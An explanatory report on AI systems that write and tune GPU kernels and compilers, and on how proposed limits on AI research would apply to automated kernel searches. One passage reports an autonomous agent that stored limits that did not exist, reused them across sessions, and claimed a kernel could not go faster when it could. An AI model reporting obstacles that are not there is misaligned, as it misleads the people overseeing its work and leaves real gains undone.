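# AI systems that optimize GPU kernels and compilers, and how limits on AI research would apply to them

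## Background: kernels, compilers and limits on AI research

AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many thousands of calculations at once. The length of a training run depends on the chips and on the small programs that run on them, called kernels. Specialists used to write all the important kernels by hand. AI systems now write and tune kernels too, and in some tests their kernels run faster than the best ones specialists have written. Over the same few years, policy researchers have drafted rules, mostly with human researchers in mind, that would limit AI development by capping the size of training runs and forbidding some kinds of research.

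### How a GPU spends its time

A kernel is a function that an application starts on the GPU, as defined in *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide for programmers. Each kernel carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two lists of numbers. Starting a kernel can set millions of threads to work, all running the same code on different pieces of the data. Training a model essentially means starting a long series of kernels over and over.

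A GPU kernel reads its data from memory that is either large and slow or small and fast. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NVIDIA's A100 GPU has 40 to 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is the slower kind despite its name and transfers data at 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, about 20 megabytes in all, which runs at roughly 19 terabytes per second. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He, 2022) compares the arrangement to a factory and a warehouse. The factory floor is quick to use but has little room, so materials and products constantly travel between the two.

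A kernel reads its inputs from the slow memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. Since a GPU can move some data while it computes on other data, the slower of the two activities sets the running time:

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses this model to determine whether memory or arithmetic limits a kernel's speed. The V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, has a peak rate of 125 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of about 900 gigabytes per second, a ratio of about 139 operations per byte. A kernel that does fewer operations than that for each byte it moves is memory-bound, because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. A kernel that does more is compute-bound. ReLU, a step that replaces every negative number with zero,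 does 0.25 operations per byte. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, does 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples at once, but only 1 when it processes a single example.

Horace He measured how much this matters with a small program that multiplied every number in a long list by 2, repeated the multiplication a set number of times, and only then wrote the results back. The running time hardly changed until the number of multiplications reached 64, because up to that point the GPU was mostly waiting for data. As the number of multiplications increased, the chip went from 0.2 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second to nearly its peak of 9.75 trillion for that type of arithmetic. Utilization, the share of the peak rate that a program achieves, thus rose from about 2% to nearly 100% on one chip with one kind of operation. Programs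 also lose time to overhead, when the GPU waits for the ordinary processor to send its next instructions.

### Fusion and tiling

Fusion joins operations that would otherwise run as separate kernels. Suppose a layer has produced N numbers, and the next steps are to add a bias (a learned constant) and then apply ReLU. With two kernels, the kernel for the bias reads N numbers and writes N sums, and the kernel for ReLU reads those N sums and writes N results. That makes about 4N memory transfers. A fused kernel reads each number once, adds the bias, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and writes the result: about 2N. (The bias values need reading too, but a layer reuses a small set of them, so they add little.)

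If N is one billion and each number takes four bytes, 4N transfers take 10.7 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, and 2N take 5.3. An A100 could finish the two billion arithmetic operations in about 0.1 milliseconds. The fused kernel does the same operations but runs up to twice as fast. The gain can be smaller in training because, as Dao and colleagues point out, the program often has to save the intermediate values for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's weights.

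Fusion can combine many more than two steps. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single kernel that runs the entire forward pass of a small language model, meaning all the computation from input to output. On an H100, the successor to NVIDIA's A100, the kernel used 78% of the memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems.

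Tiling deals with data that is too big for the on-chip memory. To multiply two n × n matrices, a GPU needs one row and one column for each of the n² outputs, and a kernel that fetched them each time would read 2n³ numbers. If it instead loads a square block, or tile, of b × b numbers from each matrix, it can use each number b times before discarding it, and the reads fall to 2n³/b. Tiles of 128 × 128 cut the reads by a factor of 128, with the same multiplications and additions. Bigger tiles would cut them further, but both tiles have to fit in the on-chip memory. At two bytes per number, a pair of 128 × 128 tiles takes 64 kilobytes, while a pair of 256 × 256 tiles takes 256 kilobytes, more than each processor on an A100 has. The best tile size therefore depends on the chip, and a kernel that suits one GPU may run inefficiently on another.

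### What compilers do, and why experts still write kernels

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip and makes many decisions that the programmer left open. It decides which values to keep in registers (the smallest and fastest storage), what order to issue the instructions in, and how many of a loop's repetitions to write out one after another. Compilers can also fuse simple chains of operations, such as adding the bias and applying the ReLU. They make these choices by general rules. When NVIDIA announced a tool for tuning its compilers, it explained that they apply the same default rules to every kernel. Its engineers chose rules that do well across a vast range of programs, so they may not be the best rules for a particular program.

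Some of the largest gains come from replacing a calculation with a different one that gives the same answer. Compilers also usually miss these gains, because they mostly rearrange the calculation the programmer wrote. The standard historical example of such a replacement is FlashAttention, a kernel that Dao and colleagues published in 2022.

Attention is the step in which a language model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with every other. A text of N tokens gives an N × N table of scores. The usual program wrote this table to slow memory, then read it back to apply softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then wrote the weights to slow memory and read them back for the last multiplication. Softmax complicates tiling because it divides by a sum over the whole row, and a tile holds only part of the row.

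Dao and colleagues got round this by having the kernel keep two running figures for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials of the scores (each taken relative to m), ℓ. When a new block arrives, the kernel combines its figures with the old ones:

$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1-m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2-m}\,\ell_2$$

The kernel then rescales its partial output to match. After the last block, the result is the same as the standard method's, not an approximation, and the kernel has never written the full table to slow memory. For the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the scores from the inputs instead of storing them.

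In a test on an A100 with the settings of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, that recomputation increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth, so the reduced traffic accounts for most of the speedup.

FlashAttention's speedup over a whole training run depends on the baseline. Training GPT-2 small on eight A100s took 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face implementation, 4.7 days with Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's own, better-tuned code) and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, and all three models predicted text equally well. Training BERT-large took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention, compared with 20.0 minutes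 with NVIDIA's record-setting code.

Dao and colleagues listed the human labor behind FlashAttention among its limitations, since each new variant of attention needs a new kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming platform, and the kernel might not carry over to other GPUs. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention's tiling exploits on-chip memory sizes that vary between GPU generations, and GPUs from the A100's generation or earlier lack the 8-bit arithmetic that speeds up FlashAttention-3. FlashAttention-4, for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, took months of manual work. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the skills for such work as rare and sought after.

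In 2022 Horace He compared compilers with people and wrote that "automated systems are no match for human ingenuity". That claim has not held up well. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, report that an AI agent at NVIDIA worked unattended for seven days and produced attention kernels up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Human engineers are still finding gains of a similar size. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average, on a different set of tests.

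### Two kinds of efficiency gain

AI development can become more efficient in two ways, and rules about research need to distinguish them. An algorithmic gain lets a developer reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, for instance through a better model design. An execution gain lets the chips do the same FLOP in less time or at lower cost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar distinction between performance per FLOP and FLOP per dollar in its 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The report puts the yearly improvement at about 3x for performance per FLOP and about 1.3x for hardware price.

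Most kernel work gives execution gains. A faster kernel gets more FLOP out of each hour on a chip, without changing the chip's price. If a training run goes from 40% to 50% utilization on the same chips, it finishes in four fifths of the time, and its size in FLOP stays the same. FlashAttention is an extreme example because it runs faster than standard attention even though, by a strict count, it performs more operations.

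Algorithmic gains have come mostly from changes other than better kernels. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the remainder comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These gains also depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate had put ten years of progress at 22,000x, but for runs as small as 10^16 FLOP the figure could be only 20x.

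The two kinds are not fully separate. Dao and colleagues also built a version of FlashAttention that skips parts of the score table, which needs fewer FLOP but gives only an approximate answer. Developers can also use the saved time to train a better model. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small could train on passages four times as long as the Megatron-LM version did, still finish sooner (3.6 days against 4.7), and predict text better.

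### Why some proposals restrict research as well as computing

A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which a rule requires approval for a training run or forbids it. Such thresholds are appealing because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which makes them hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

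They pair the threshold with a research restriction, a rule under which certain research is forbidden or monitored however much computing it uses, because algorithmic gains reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the FLOP needed fall threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Authorities now forbid training runs of the first size, but they do not monitor runs below the second. A slower rate would only delay the problem. The rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives one estimate, based on Meta's LLaMA 2 models, of 4x a year, with a 95% interval from 1x (no progress) to 10x.

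Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the necessary FLOP by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such step could come with little warning. Methods other than deep learning might need far less computing from the start, so a cap on FLOP would barely restrict them. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary.

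This argument only partly applies to kernels. A faster kernel leaves the FLOP count roughly unchanged, so it cannot bring a forbidden run under the threshold. It does let fewer chips finish the same run in the same time, which matters because inspectors would be looking for chips.

The other difficulty is about who does the research. Scher and colleagues expect verification to be easier because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the relevant skills, and governments can interview them and set up whistleblower programs. In an automated kernel search, an AI system repeatedly proposes kernels, tests and times them, and builds on the best. A person starts the search and chooses its target, but may not know what it will find or understand the result. This leaves open whether a research restriction applies to the decision to start the search, to the search as it runs, or to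 the use of what it finds.

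## How AI systems search for faster kernels

An automated kernel search starts from a reference implementation, usually a few lines in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. The reference is slow, but it gives the correct output for any input. A person also chooses the GPU, the input sizes to optimize for and how much rounding error to accept. After that, the system repeats a short loop:

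```
archive = [reference implementation]
until the time or the budget runs out:
    examples = select(archive)         # what the model sees next
    kernel   = model(task, examples)   # the model writes a candidate
    if kernel does not compile: continue
    if its output is wrong on any test input: continue
    time     = measure(kernel)         # on the target GPU
    add (kernel, time, parent) to archive
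return the fastest correct kernel in the archive
```

The parent is the earlier kernel that the new one modifies. Many systems also show the model its compiler errors and wrong outputs so it can fix a failed attempt.

Timing needs some care, because a kernel can run faster when its data is still in the chip's cache from the previous run. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe a system at Amazon that runs each candidate 10 times to warm up and 50 times for the measurement. It clears the cache before each run, and the candidate has the GPU to itself. The score is the geometric mean of the speedups over all n input sizes:

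$$R(k) = \left(\prod_{w} \frac{t_b(w)}{t_k(w)}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here t_b(w) is the baseline's running time on input size w, and t_k(w) is the new kernel's. A kernel that is four times as fast as the baseline on one size and no faster on another scores √(4 × 1) = 2.

Systems differ mostly in the `select` and `model` lines. Chen and colleagues, who built NVIDIA's AVO agent, write the usual arrangement as

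$$x_{t+1} = \text{Generate}(\text{Sample}(P_t))$$

where P_t is the archive after t steps and x_{t+1} is the next candidate. Sample is a fixed rule that picks earlier kernels, and Generate is a language model that writes a new one from them.

### Evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses this arrangement for many kinds of programs, including kernels. An ensemble of language models writes the candidates, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database stores the results. People supply the starting program and the evaluators. Sakana AI built its AI CUDA Engineer on a similar evolutionary pattern.

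Chen and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database as holding several separate populations, called islands. Its design draws on MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best solution of each type instead of the best solutions overall, so that near-copies of one good program don't crowd out every other design. A prompt sampler picks one program as the parent and others as inspiration, using fixed rules based on both score and variety.

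In this setup, the model gets the chosen programs and writes one new program, without testing it or looking anything up. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, credit AlphaEvolve with a 32% speedup of a FlashAttention kernel. They also cite measurements in which 30 to 55% of the CUDA kernels from evolutionary systems were incorrect.

### Training the model on kernel tasks

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, whereas evolutionary search normally leaves the model unchanged and keeps what it finds in the archive. The model writes kernels for a training task, the evaluation harness scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kernels more likely. This takes time and compute before it produces a useful kernel, but the trained model can apply what it learned to new tasks. People choose the training tasks and define the reward.

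Kevin-32B, from Cognition AI, makes 16 parallel attempts at a problem and refines each one over 8 turns. Its developers gave zero reward to any answer that handed the work back to PyTorch. CUDA Agent (2026) trains the model to act as an agent, working through a task with tools and written skills instead of answering once. Qu and colleagues list automated verification and profiling among its safeguards. Its developers tested it on NVIDIA's H20 GPUs with KernelBench, a public set of 250 kernel-writing problems. TTT-Discover keeps training the model while it searches for a solution to a single problem, although a fixed rule still chooses which earlier attempt to extend.

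Qu and colleagues observe that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the kernels that match expert libraries or lead public rankings have come from systems that run unmodified models inside a search loop, including their own. The comparison with specially trained models is loose, because most of those have results only on KernelBench, usually on older chips.

### Agents that run the loop themselves

AVO hands both the selection and the writing to a coding agent:

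$$x_{t+1} = \text{Agent}(P_t, K, f)$$

K is a library of reference material, including chip specifications and FlashAttention-4's source code, and f is the scoring function. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, chooses which earlier versions to read, what to change and when to test. It can try and discard many edits before it adds a version to the archive. In the seven-day run that produced a kernel faster than FlashAttention-4, the agent explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions, each correct and at least as fast as the best version before it.

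One of AVO's changes was to the step in which FlashAttention rescales its partial output after a row's running maximum changes. Version 19 of AVO's kernel skipped the rescaling if no thread needed it, but checking this made threads wait for one another at every block. Version 20 always computed the rescaling factor and used 1 when no rescaling was necessary. This added a little arithmetic but removed the waiting, and it let the agent replace a slow memory instruction with a lighter one. Throughput rose 8.1% when every token could attend to every other, and 1.6% when tokens could attend only to earlier ones.

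An agent that runs for days can also get stuck. AVO sometimes fixed one compiler error only to expose another, or alternated between a fast kernel that was wrong and a correct one that was slow. A supervising process detects when the agent is stuck and proposes new directions. In tests that gave the agent 24 hours per task, Chen and colleagues found that switching off this process raised the best kernel's time on one attention task from 18.39 to 34.57 microseconds. Removing the reference library had a much smaller effect, raising the time to 18.84 microseconds.

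AVO's developers also compared it with three evolutionary systems, one of them an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. Given equal time on three tasks, AVO produced kernels about 31% faster than the strongest competitor's. This is the best evidence for letting the agent run the loop, but it comes from the developers themselves and doesn't include the original AlphaEvolve.

Kernel Design Agents (KDA), a similar project, combines an agent workflow with a reference collection called KernelWiki and leaves the model unchanged. Its developers tested it in a kernel-writing contest on Blackwell GPUs. Qu and colleagues credit the project to NVIDIA, but Oliaro and colleagues credit it to MIT's HAN Lab.

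Meta had a different reason to automate the work, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025). The company runs more than 1,500 ad-ranking models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. Adapting a kernel to one of these platforms took an expert two to eight weeks. When a kernel was missing, Meta had to run part of the model on separate ordinary servers, which could be worse than using a slow kernel. In one case, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds with the extra servers and within 61 milliseconds without them.

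KernelEvolve has the same parts as the loop above: a policy for selecting earlier kernels, an operator that writes new ones, a scoring function and a rule for stopping. It also retrieves facts about the target chip and adds them to the model's prompt. Meta needs this for MTIA because public training data contains little or nothing about the chip. Meta's engineers report that KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems, achieved speedups of up to 17x over PyTorch in production, and cut development time from weeks to hours.

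Reference material seems to help most when the model doesn't already know the hardware. On NVIDIA's chips, AVO lost little performance without its library, and Qu and colleagues found no measurable benefit from making their agents read reference documents. Across 233 problems, agents required to read the documents produced kernels 0.981 times as fast as those from agents that could choose whether to read them. Technical faults put the agents with required reading at some disadvantage, so the requirement may still have a small benefit.

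### Using the hardware's limits as a guide

A profiler measures how a kernel uses the chip, for instance how much memory bandwidth it reaches. It doesn't show the agent whether a different design would be much faster. If a bias and a ReLU run as two separate kernels, a profiler could show both at full memory bandwidth, even though fusing them could halve the time.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that supplies this missing information. It estimates a kernel's shortest possible run time from the operations the task requires, the data it has to move and the chip's specifications. The agent compares its current kernel with that limit, lists possible changes, ranks them, tries the best ones and records the results. If a kernel is close to the limit or has stopped improving,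 the system can stop and use the remaining attempts on another problem. Stopping early saved 19 to 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

The agents also write code in a compact language, whose grammar is about 170 lines long, and a compiler turns that code into full GPU code. On 59 KernelBench problems, the kernels that a small model, GPT-5-mini, wrote directly in low-level code ran 0.40 times as fast as PyTorch. Using the compact language raised this to 1.27 times, and adding the hardware limits raised it to 1.56 times. Most of the gain in this test came from giving the model an easier language to write in.

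Hari and colleagues also timed one run of 40 attempts. Calls to the model took about 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling the kernels took the other 79%, so speeding up the model alone could have shortened the run by at most about a fifth.

### CompoundingKernel: over a thousand agents at once

Amazon's CompoundingKernel is one of the largest searches so far, with more than a thousand agent sessions running at once. It targeted SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems drawn from 124 real models, which NVIDIA scores on its B200 GPU. For each problem the agents got a PyTorch definition, the input sizes and the number formats, but no reference kernels, results from earlier runs or official scores. Qu and colleagues describe this as starting "from zero", although the agents had other sources of knowledge. Every agent was an instance of Claude Opus 5.5, a model trained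 on public code, and could read the web, a public wiki and parts of NVIDIA's kernel library.

Each problem has its own archive, a database of every correct kernel with its timings and the kernel it was derived from. Agents can search the archive, but only the evaluation harness can add to it. The agents keep no memory of their own, so the staff could stop them all, repair the tools and restart them without losing progress. The staff did this more than a dozen times.

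Each problem has one controller agent, which reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on or starts a new design, and writes a direction for each free slot. Each child agent takes one kernel and one direction, makes the change, and normally stops at its first correct result. Children test their code on one input size before the full evaluation, which helps explain why 98.4% of the evaluated kernels were correct.

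The controller can also build on slow kernels. On one problem, a language-model layer in 4-bit arithmetic, the search already had a kernel 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller asked for a new attention design. The first attempt reached only 1.52x. Values were spilling out of the registers into slower memory, and the next child partly fixed this and reached 7.10x. A third child put the new attention into the best kernel at the time, raising its speed from 12.93x to 13.97x. Descendants of the slow attempt eventually reached 27.36x, about 10% faster than the best kernel that did not descend from it, which reached 24.87x.

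Other systems handle such setbacks differently. In *KernelArc* (2026), an agent returns to its best archived kernel after a failed attempt and can record the failure as a trap to avoid. AVO saves only versions that match or beat its best, although its agent can work through slower ones before saving.

#### The speedup and the baseline

By November 11, 2026, CompoundingKernel was first in the three public rankings its developers had entered, which cover 209 problems. In NVIDIA's timings, its kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 4.40x over the benchmark's baseline and a median speedup of 3.78x, though two were slower than the baseline. The system produced kernels that passed NVIDIA's correctness tests for all 235 problems, but Qu and colleagues did not publish official timings for the 26 outside those rankings.

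The baseline is an optimized PyTorch implementation that NVIDIA has not released. On Amazon's machines, the kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code compiled with torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler. This speedup is larger than the one over NVIDIA's baseline because the compiled code is only about half as fast as that baseline and Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed. The speedup over NVIDIA's baseline is the better guide to what the search added.

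The first 2% of candidates accounted for 81% of the total gain in benchmark score over the first correct kernels. The rest of the run gave much smaller gains, but these determined many of the rankings on individual problems.

#### The controller against a coded rule

To find out whether a language model makes a good controller, Qu and colleagues built a second version in which an ordinary program did the selecting. It searched the tree of parents and children and gave each kernel n a priority:

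$$\text{priority}(n) = \frac{\text{speedup}(n)}{\text{best speedup}} + 0.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|A|+1)}{\text{children}(n)+1}}$$

|A| is the number of kernels in the archive. The left-hand term favors fast kernels, and the right-hand term favors kernels that few attempts have built on. In an archive of 100 kernels, the fastest one scores 1 + 0.61 = 1.61 if it already has five children. A kernel at 80% of its speed with no children scores 0.8 + 1.50 = 2.30, so the program tries the slower one next.

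Both versions had a 24-hour limit, and both found correct kernels for 38 problems. The language-model controller's kernel was faster on 35 of them, by 14% on average, but the controller had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts as the program. When the comparison included only as many of the controller's attempts as the program had made, the controller's kernel was faster on 15 problems and slower on 23.

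The language model's choices were therefore about as good as the formula's, and it did better because it got more done. The program left places empty while it waited for a whole batch of children to finish, whereas the controller filled each place as soon as it was free. A coded rule that did the same might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one.

#### Measurements as the bottleneck

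Early in an Amazon run, about five jobs were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU for its entire call, including 12 to 15 seconds of start-up and the time the CPU spent compiling the kernel. The team moved compilation out of the reservation, cut start-up to milliseconds, and made several other changes. The system then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour with the same GPUs and the same number of agent slots.

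Qu and colleagues conclude that the useful size of such a search depends on how quickly it can produce trustworthy timings, not on how many agents it has. More agents would only have lengthened the queue. This fits the breakdown by Hari and colleagues, in which the model accounted for a fifth of the time. But the conclusion is an inference, since the Amazon team changed several things at once and never varied the number of agents.

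More attempts don't guarantee better kernels either. In an early test on four problems, OpenAI's Codex generated four to seven times as many candidate kernels as the alternatives but did not get the best results, although the budgets were unequal.

### What people still do

In all of these systems, people choose the target and decide what counts as a correct and fast kernel. The systems differ much more in how much people guide the search after it starts.

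*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents at the Chinese company Intellifusion. A planner agent reads the best kernel so far and its performance profile, then proposes directions. Several coder agents try these in parallel, and a synthesizer agent merges the best results. The coder agents may edit the kernel but not the tests. People wrote the workflow and the rules against cheating but did not review or edit the kernel code.

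Luo and colleagues had to step in when the search stalled. The agents kept making small adjustments after these had stopped helping, and sometimes threw out a good change because an unrelated bug had made it look bad. They also missed useful reference code unless someone pointed it out. The researchers think that limited knowledge of GPU programming is enough to give this kind of help.

The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens across three kernels. In the official test of a 2026 contest, their kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, an expert-built library. The best listed entry in the category for agents with human assistance ran 1.68 times as fast.

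Oliaro and colleagues tried to measure how much human guidance adds. They first built an autonomous agent with parsed profiler reports, a searchable library and a store of lessons from earlier attempts. After 133 steps and about 62 hours, its best attention kernel was half as fast as FlashAttention-3. Nearly all its candidate kernels were correct, but its stored lessons included limits that did not exist, and the agent accepted them in each new session. An agent called KernelSeek, with a person asking it questions, reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed in the same week, on the same machine and tests.

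The questions were short and contained no solutions. One was about which test cases were lowering the average. The agent had been tuning cases that were already reasonably fast, and now found that others were falling back on code about 100 times slower than FlashAttention-3. Fixing those raised the average from 0.44x to 0.96x in four hours. Later, the agent claimed that one case could not exceed 0.84x because of the number of registers. The person asked whether that was true, and the case eventually reached about 0.95x.

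These results come from one run of each agent, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel. The person also had systems expertise. Oliaro and colleagues have since collected 101 general questions for an agent to ask itself, but they have not tested whether the list can replace a person.

Telling an agent in a stalled search to think differently may not be enough. Qu and colleagues told such agents to try a structural change and saw no benefit on four problems, mainly because the agents rarely made one. In KernelSeek, the questions that helped required the agent to get a particular measurement and then explain it. In AVO and CompoundingKernel, a supervising process or a controller supplies new directions, and both systems produced leading kernels without people steering each attempt.

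| System | What people do before the search | While it runs | With the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVO | Write the scoring function and assemble the reference library | Nothing, for seven days | Ask the agent to adapt the kernel to a related type of attention |
| Workflow of Luo and colleagues | Define the agents' roles, the tests and the rules | Supply references and redirect stalled searches | Enter kernels in a contest |
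| KernelSeek | Set the goal and the test cases | Send 162 messages over 16 sessions, against about 11,500 tool calls by the agent | Publish the kernels and the records of the sessions |
| CompoundingKernel | Build the system and choose the benchmark | Approve repairs to the tools and allocate agents to problems | Choose which kernels to submit and approve each publication |

In one experiment, KernelArc's developers gave a single agent even more direction. It had eight hours to improve a textbook matrix-multiplication kernel, with a human-written playbook that already identified the right optimizations. The developers present this as a deliberately favorable case, so it can't show what the agent would have found without the playbook.

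People also had a larger role in CompoundingKernel than their absence from its inner loop suggests. Staff saw the public rankings, which the agents never did, and from October 25, 2026, they moved agents toward problems on which Amazon was close behind the leader. They also added a few notes to some agents' instructions, including suggestions about kernel design.

Before a kernel was released, it had to pass automated checks and a review against a checklist, and a person had to approve it. That person could not realistically have read all the code, because the median kernel was about 7,000 lines long. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents write kernels faster than people can audit them.

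## How AI tunes compilers and rewrites their output

A compiler turns a kernel's source code into instructions for the chip, and its choices can affect how fast the kernel runs. An automated search can try other settings for those choices. An AI system can also edit the compiler's output or do part of the compiler's job itself.

### Why one set of rules rarely fits every program

Register allocation determines how many registers each thread gets. One processor on an A100 has 65,536 registers and room for 2,048 threads, so each thread can have 32 registers when the processor is full. If a kernel uses 64 per thread, only 1,024 threads fit, and the processor has fewer threads to switch to while others wait for memory. If the compiler limits each thread to 32, the values that don't fit spill into slower memory. The better choice depends on how often the kernel waits for data and how often it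 needs the spilled values.

Instruction scheduling sets the order of instructions. A compiler can put a load well ahead of the calculation that uses the data, so the data arrives in time, but the load then occupies a register for longer. Loop unrolling writes out several repetitions of a loop in a row. A loop that adds up 1,000 numbers checks 1,000 times whether it has finished. If the compiler unrolls it by a factor of four, the loop checks 250 times and can fetch four numbers together, but it uses more registers and the code is longer.

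These choices interact, and a compiler normally makes them without running the program. According to *KernelAgent*, a PyTorch post about another kernel-writing system, most compiler rules rely on static models of the hardware rather than measurements. This is one reason the default rules can be wrong for the one kernel a company runs all day.

### Searching over compiler settings

In autotuning, a program compiles the kernel with many different settings, times each version and keeps the fastest, instead of relying on the compiler's estimate. It usually can't try every combination, because twenty settings with four possible values each would give about a trillion.

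CompileIQ, which NVIDIA released with CUDA 13.3 in 2026, searches for better compiler configurations with a genetic algorithm. This kind of search is decades old and needs no language model, though NVIDIA calls the tool AI-powered. The user writes a function that compiles the kernel with a given configuration, times it and returns a score. CompileIQ scores a population of configurations, keeps the best, and makes new ones by combining their settings (crossover) and changing some at random (mutation). NVIDIA's example uses a population of 32 over 20 generations, which requires several hundred compilations and timings.

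The result is an "advanced controls file", which the user passes to the compiler when building the kernel. The file sets internal options that no public compiler flag exposes, covering register allocation, scheduling and loops. The tool works with NVCC, NVIDIA's compiler for CUDA programs, and PTXAS, which turns NVIDIA's low-level language PTX into machine instructions.

CompileIQ can also optimize for run time, compile time and power consumption together. There may be no configuration that is best at all three, so the search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without losing on another. For example, if one version of a kernel takes 10 milliseconds at 300 watts, a second takes 11 at 250, and a third takes 12 at 310, the third drops out because the first is faster and uses less power. The choice between the first two depends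 on whether the user cares more about speed or power.

The reported gain at Meta is up to 15%, on kernels from TritonBench (a public test set) and on kernels written in Helion, a language for GPU programming. This is thin evidence, because the number is a maximum and NVIDIA's announcement gives it only in an AI-generated summary that refers to a conference talk.

A long search can be worthwhile even for a small gain if the kernel runs often enough. NVIDIA estimates that matrix multiplications and attention make up more than 90% of the computation when a language model answers requests, so an operator needs to tune only a few kernels. The PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang (2024) argues that autotuning makes most sense for serving finished models. In training, faster kernels have to make up for the tuning time before the run ends, while a finished model may stay in service for much longer.

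### Rewriting code the compiler has already optimized

CompileIQ can only choose among versions of the code that NVIDIA's compilers can already generate. Google DeepMind went further by using AlphaEvolve to edit a compiler's output.

The compiler was XLA, which translates machine-learning programs in several stages. Each stage produces an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the program between source code and machine instructions, and each IR includes more detail about the hardware than the last. AlphaEvolve edited the IR of a FlashAttention kernel and of the code that prepared its inputs and processed its outputs. XLA had already optimized this IR, which engineers normally read for debugging but don't edit. The evaluation harness compared every proposed version with the unmodified code on random inputs.

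Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the FlashAttention kernel ran up to 32.5% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster. If 32.5% means 1.325 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by about a quarter. The baseline was XLA's output for one configuration of one Transformer, which Google used on GPUs to answer requests at scale. The result therefore shows the improvement over XLA in that case, but not how the kernel compares with specialists' fastest FlashAttention kernels or how much faster a training run would be.

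Human experts also confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. That was feasible for one kernel but would be much harder for a large collection like CompoundingKernel's.

### Agents that do the compiler's work

Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, launched its Together Compiler on November 4, 2026. The system uses AI agents rather than fixed rules to rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass, and the agents try hundreds of candidates in a single run.

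Together AI claims up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X chip. Cross (2026) reports in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that this figure comes from the company's own benchmarks and that nobody had published an independent check. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* gives a smaller figure, also self-reported, with a clearer baseline. On an NVIDIA B200, the compiler's code for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, produced 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than the 1,649 produced by hand-written megakernels.

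An engineer has to approve every change before it goes into production, however well it did in testing. Together AI has not published how the engineers review changes, so it is hard to judge how much protection the review gives.

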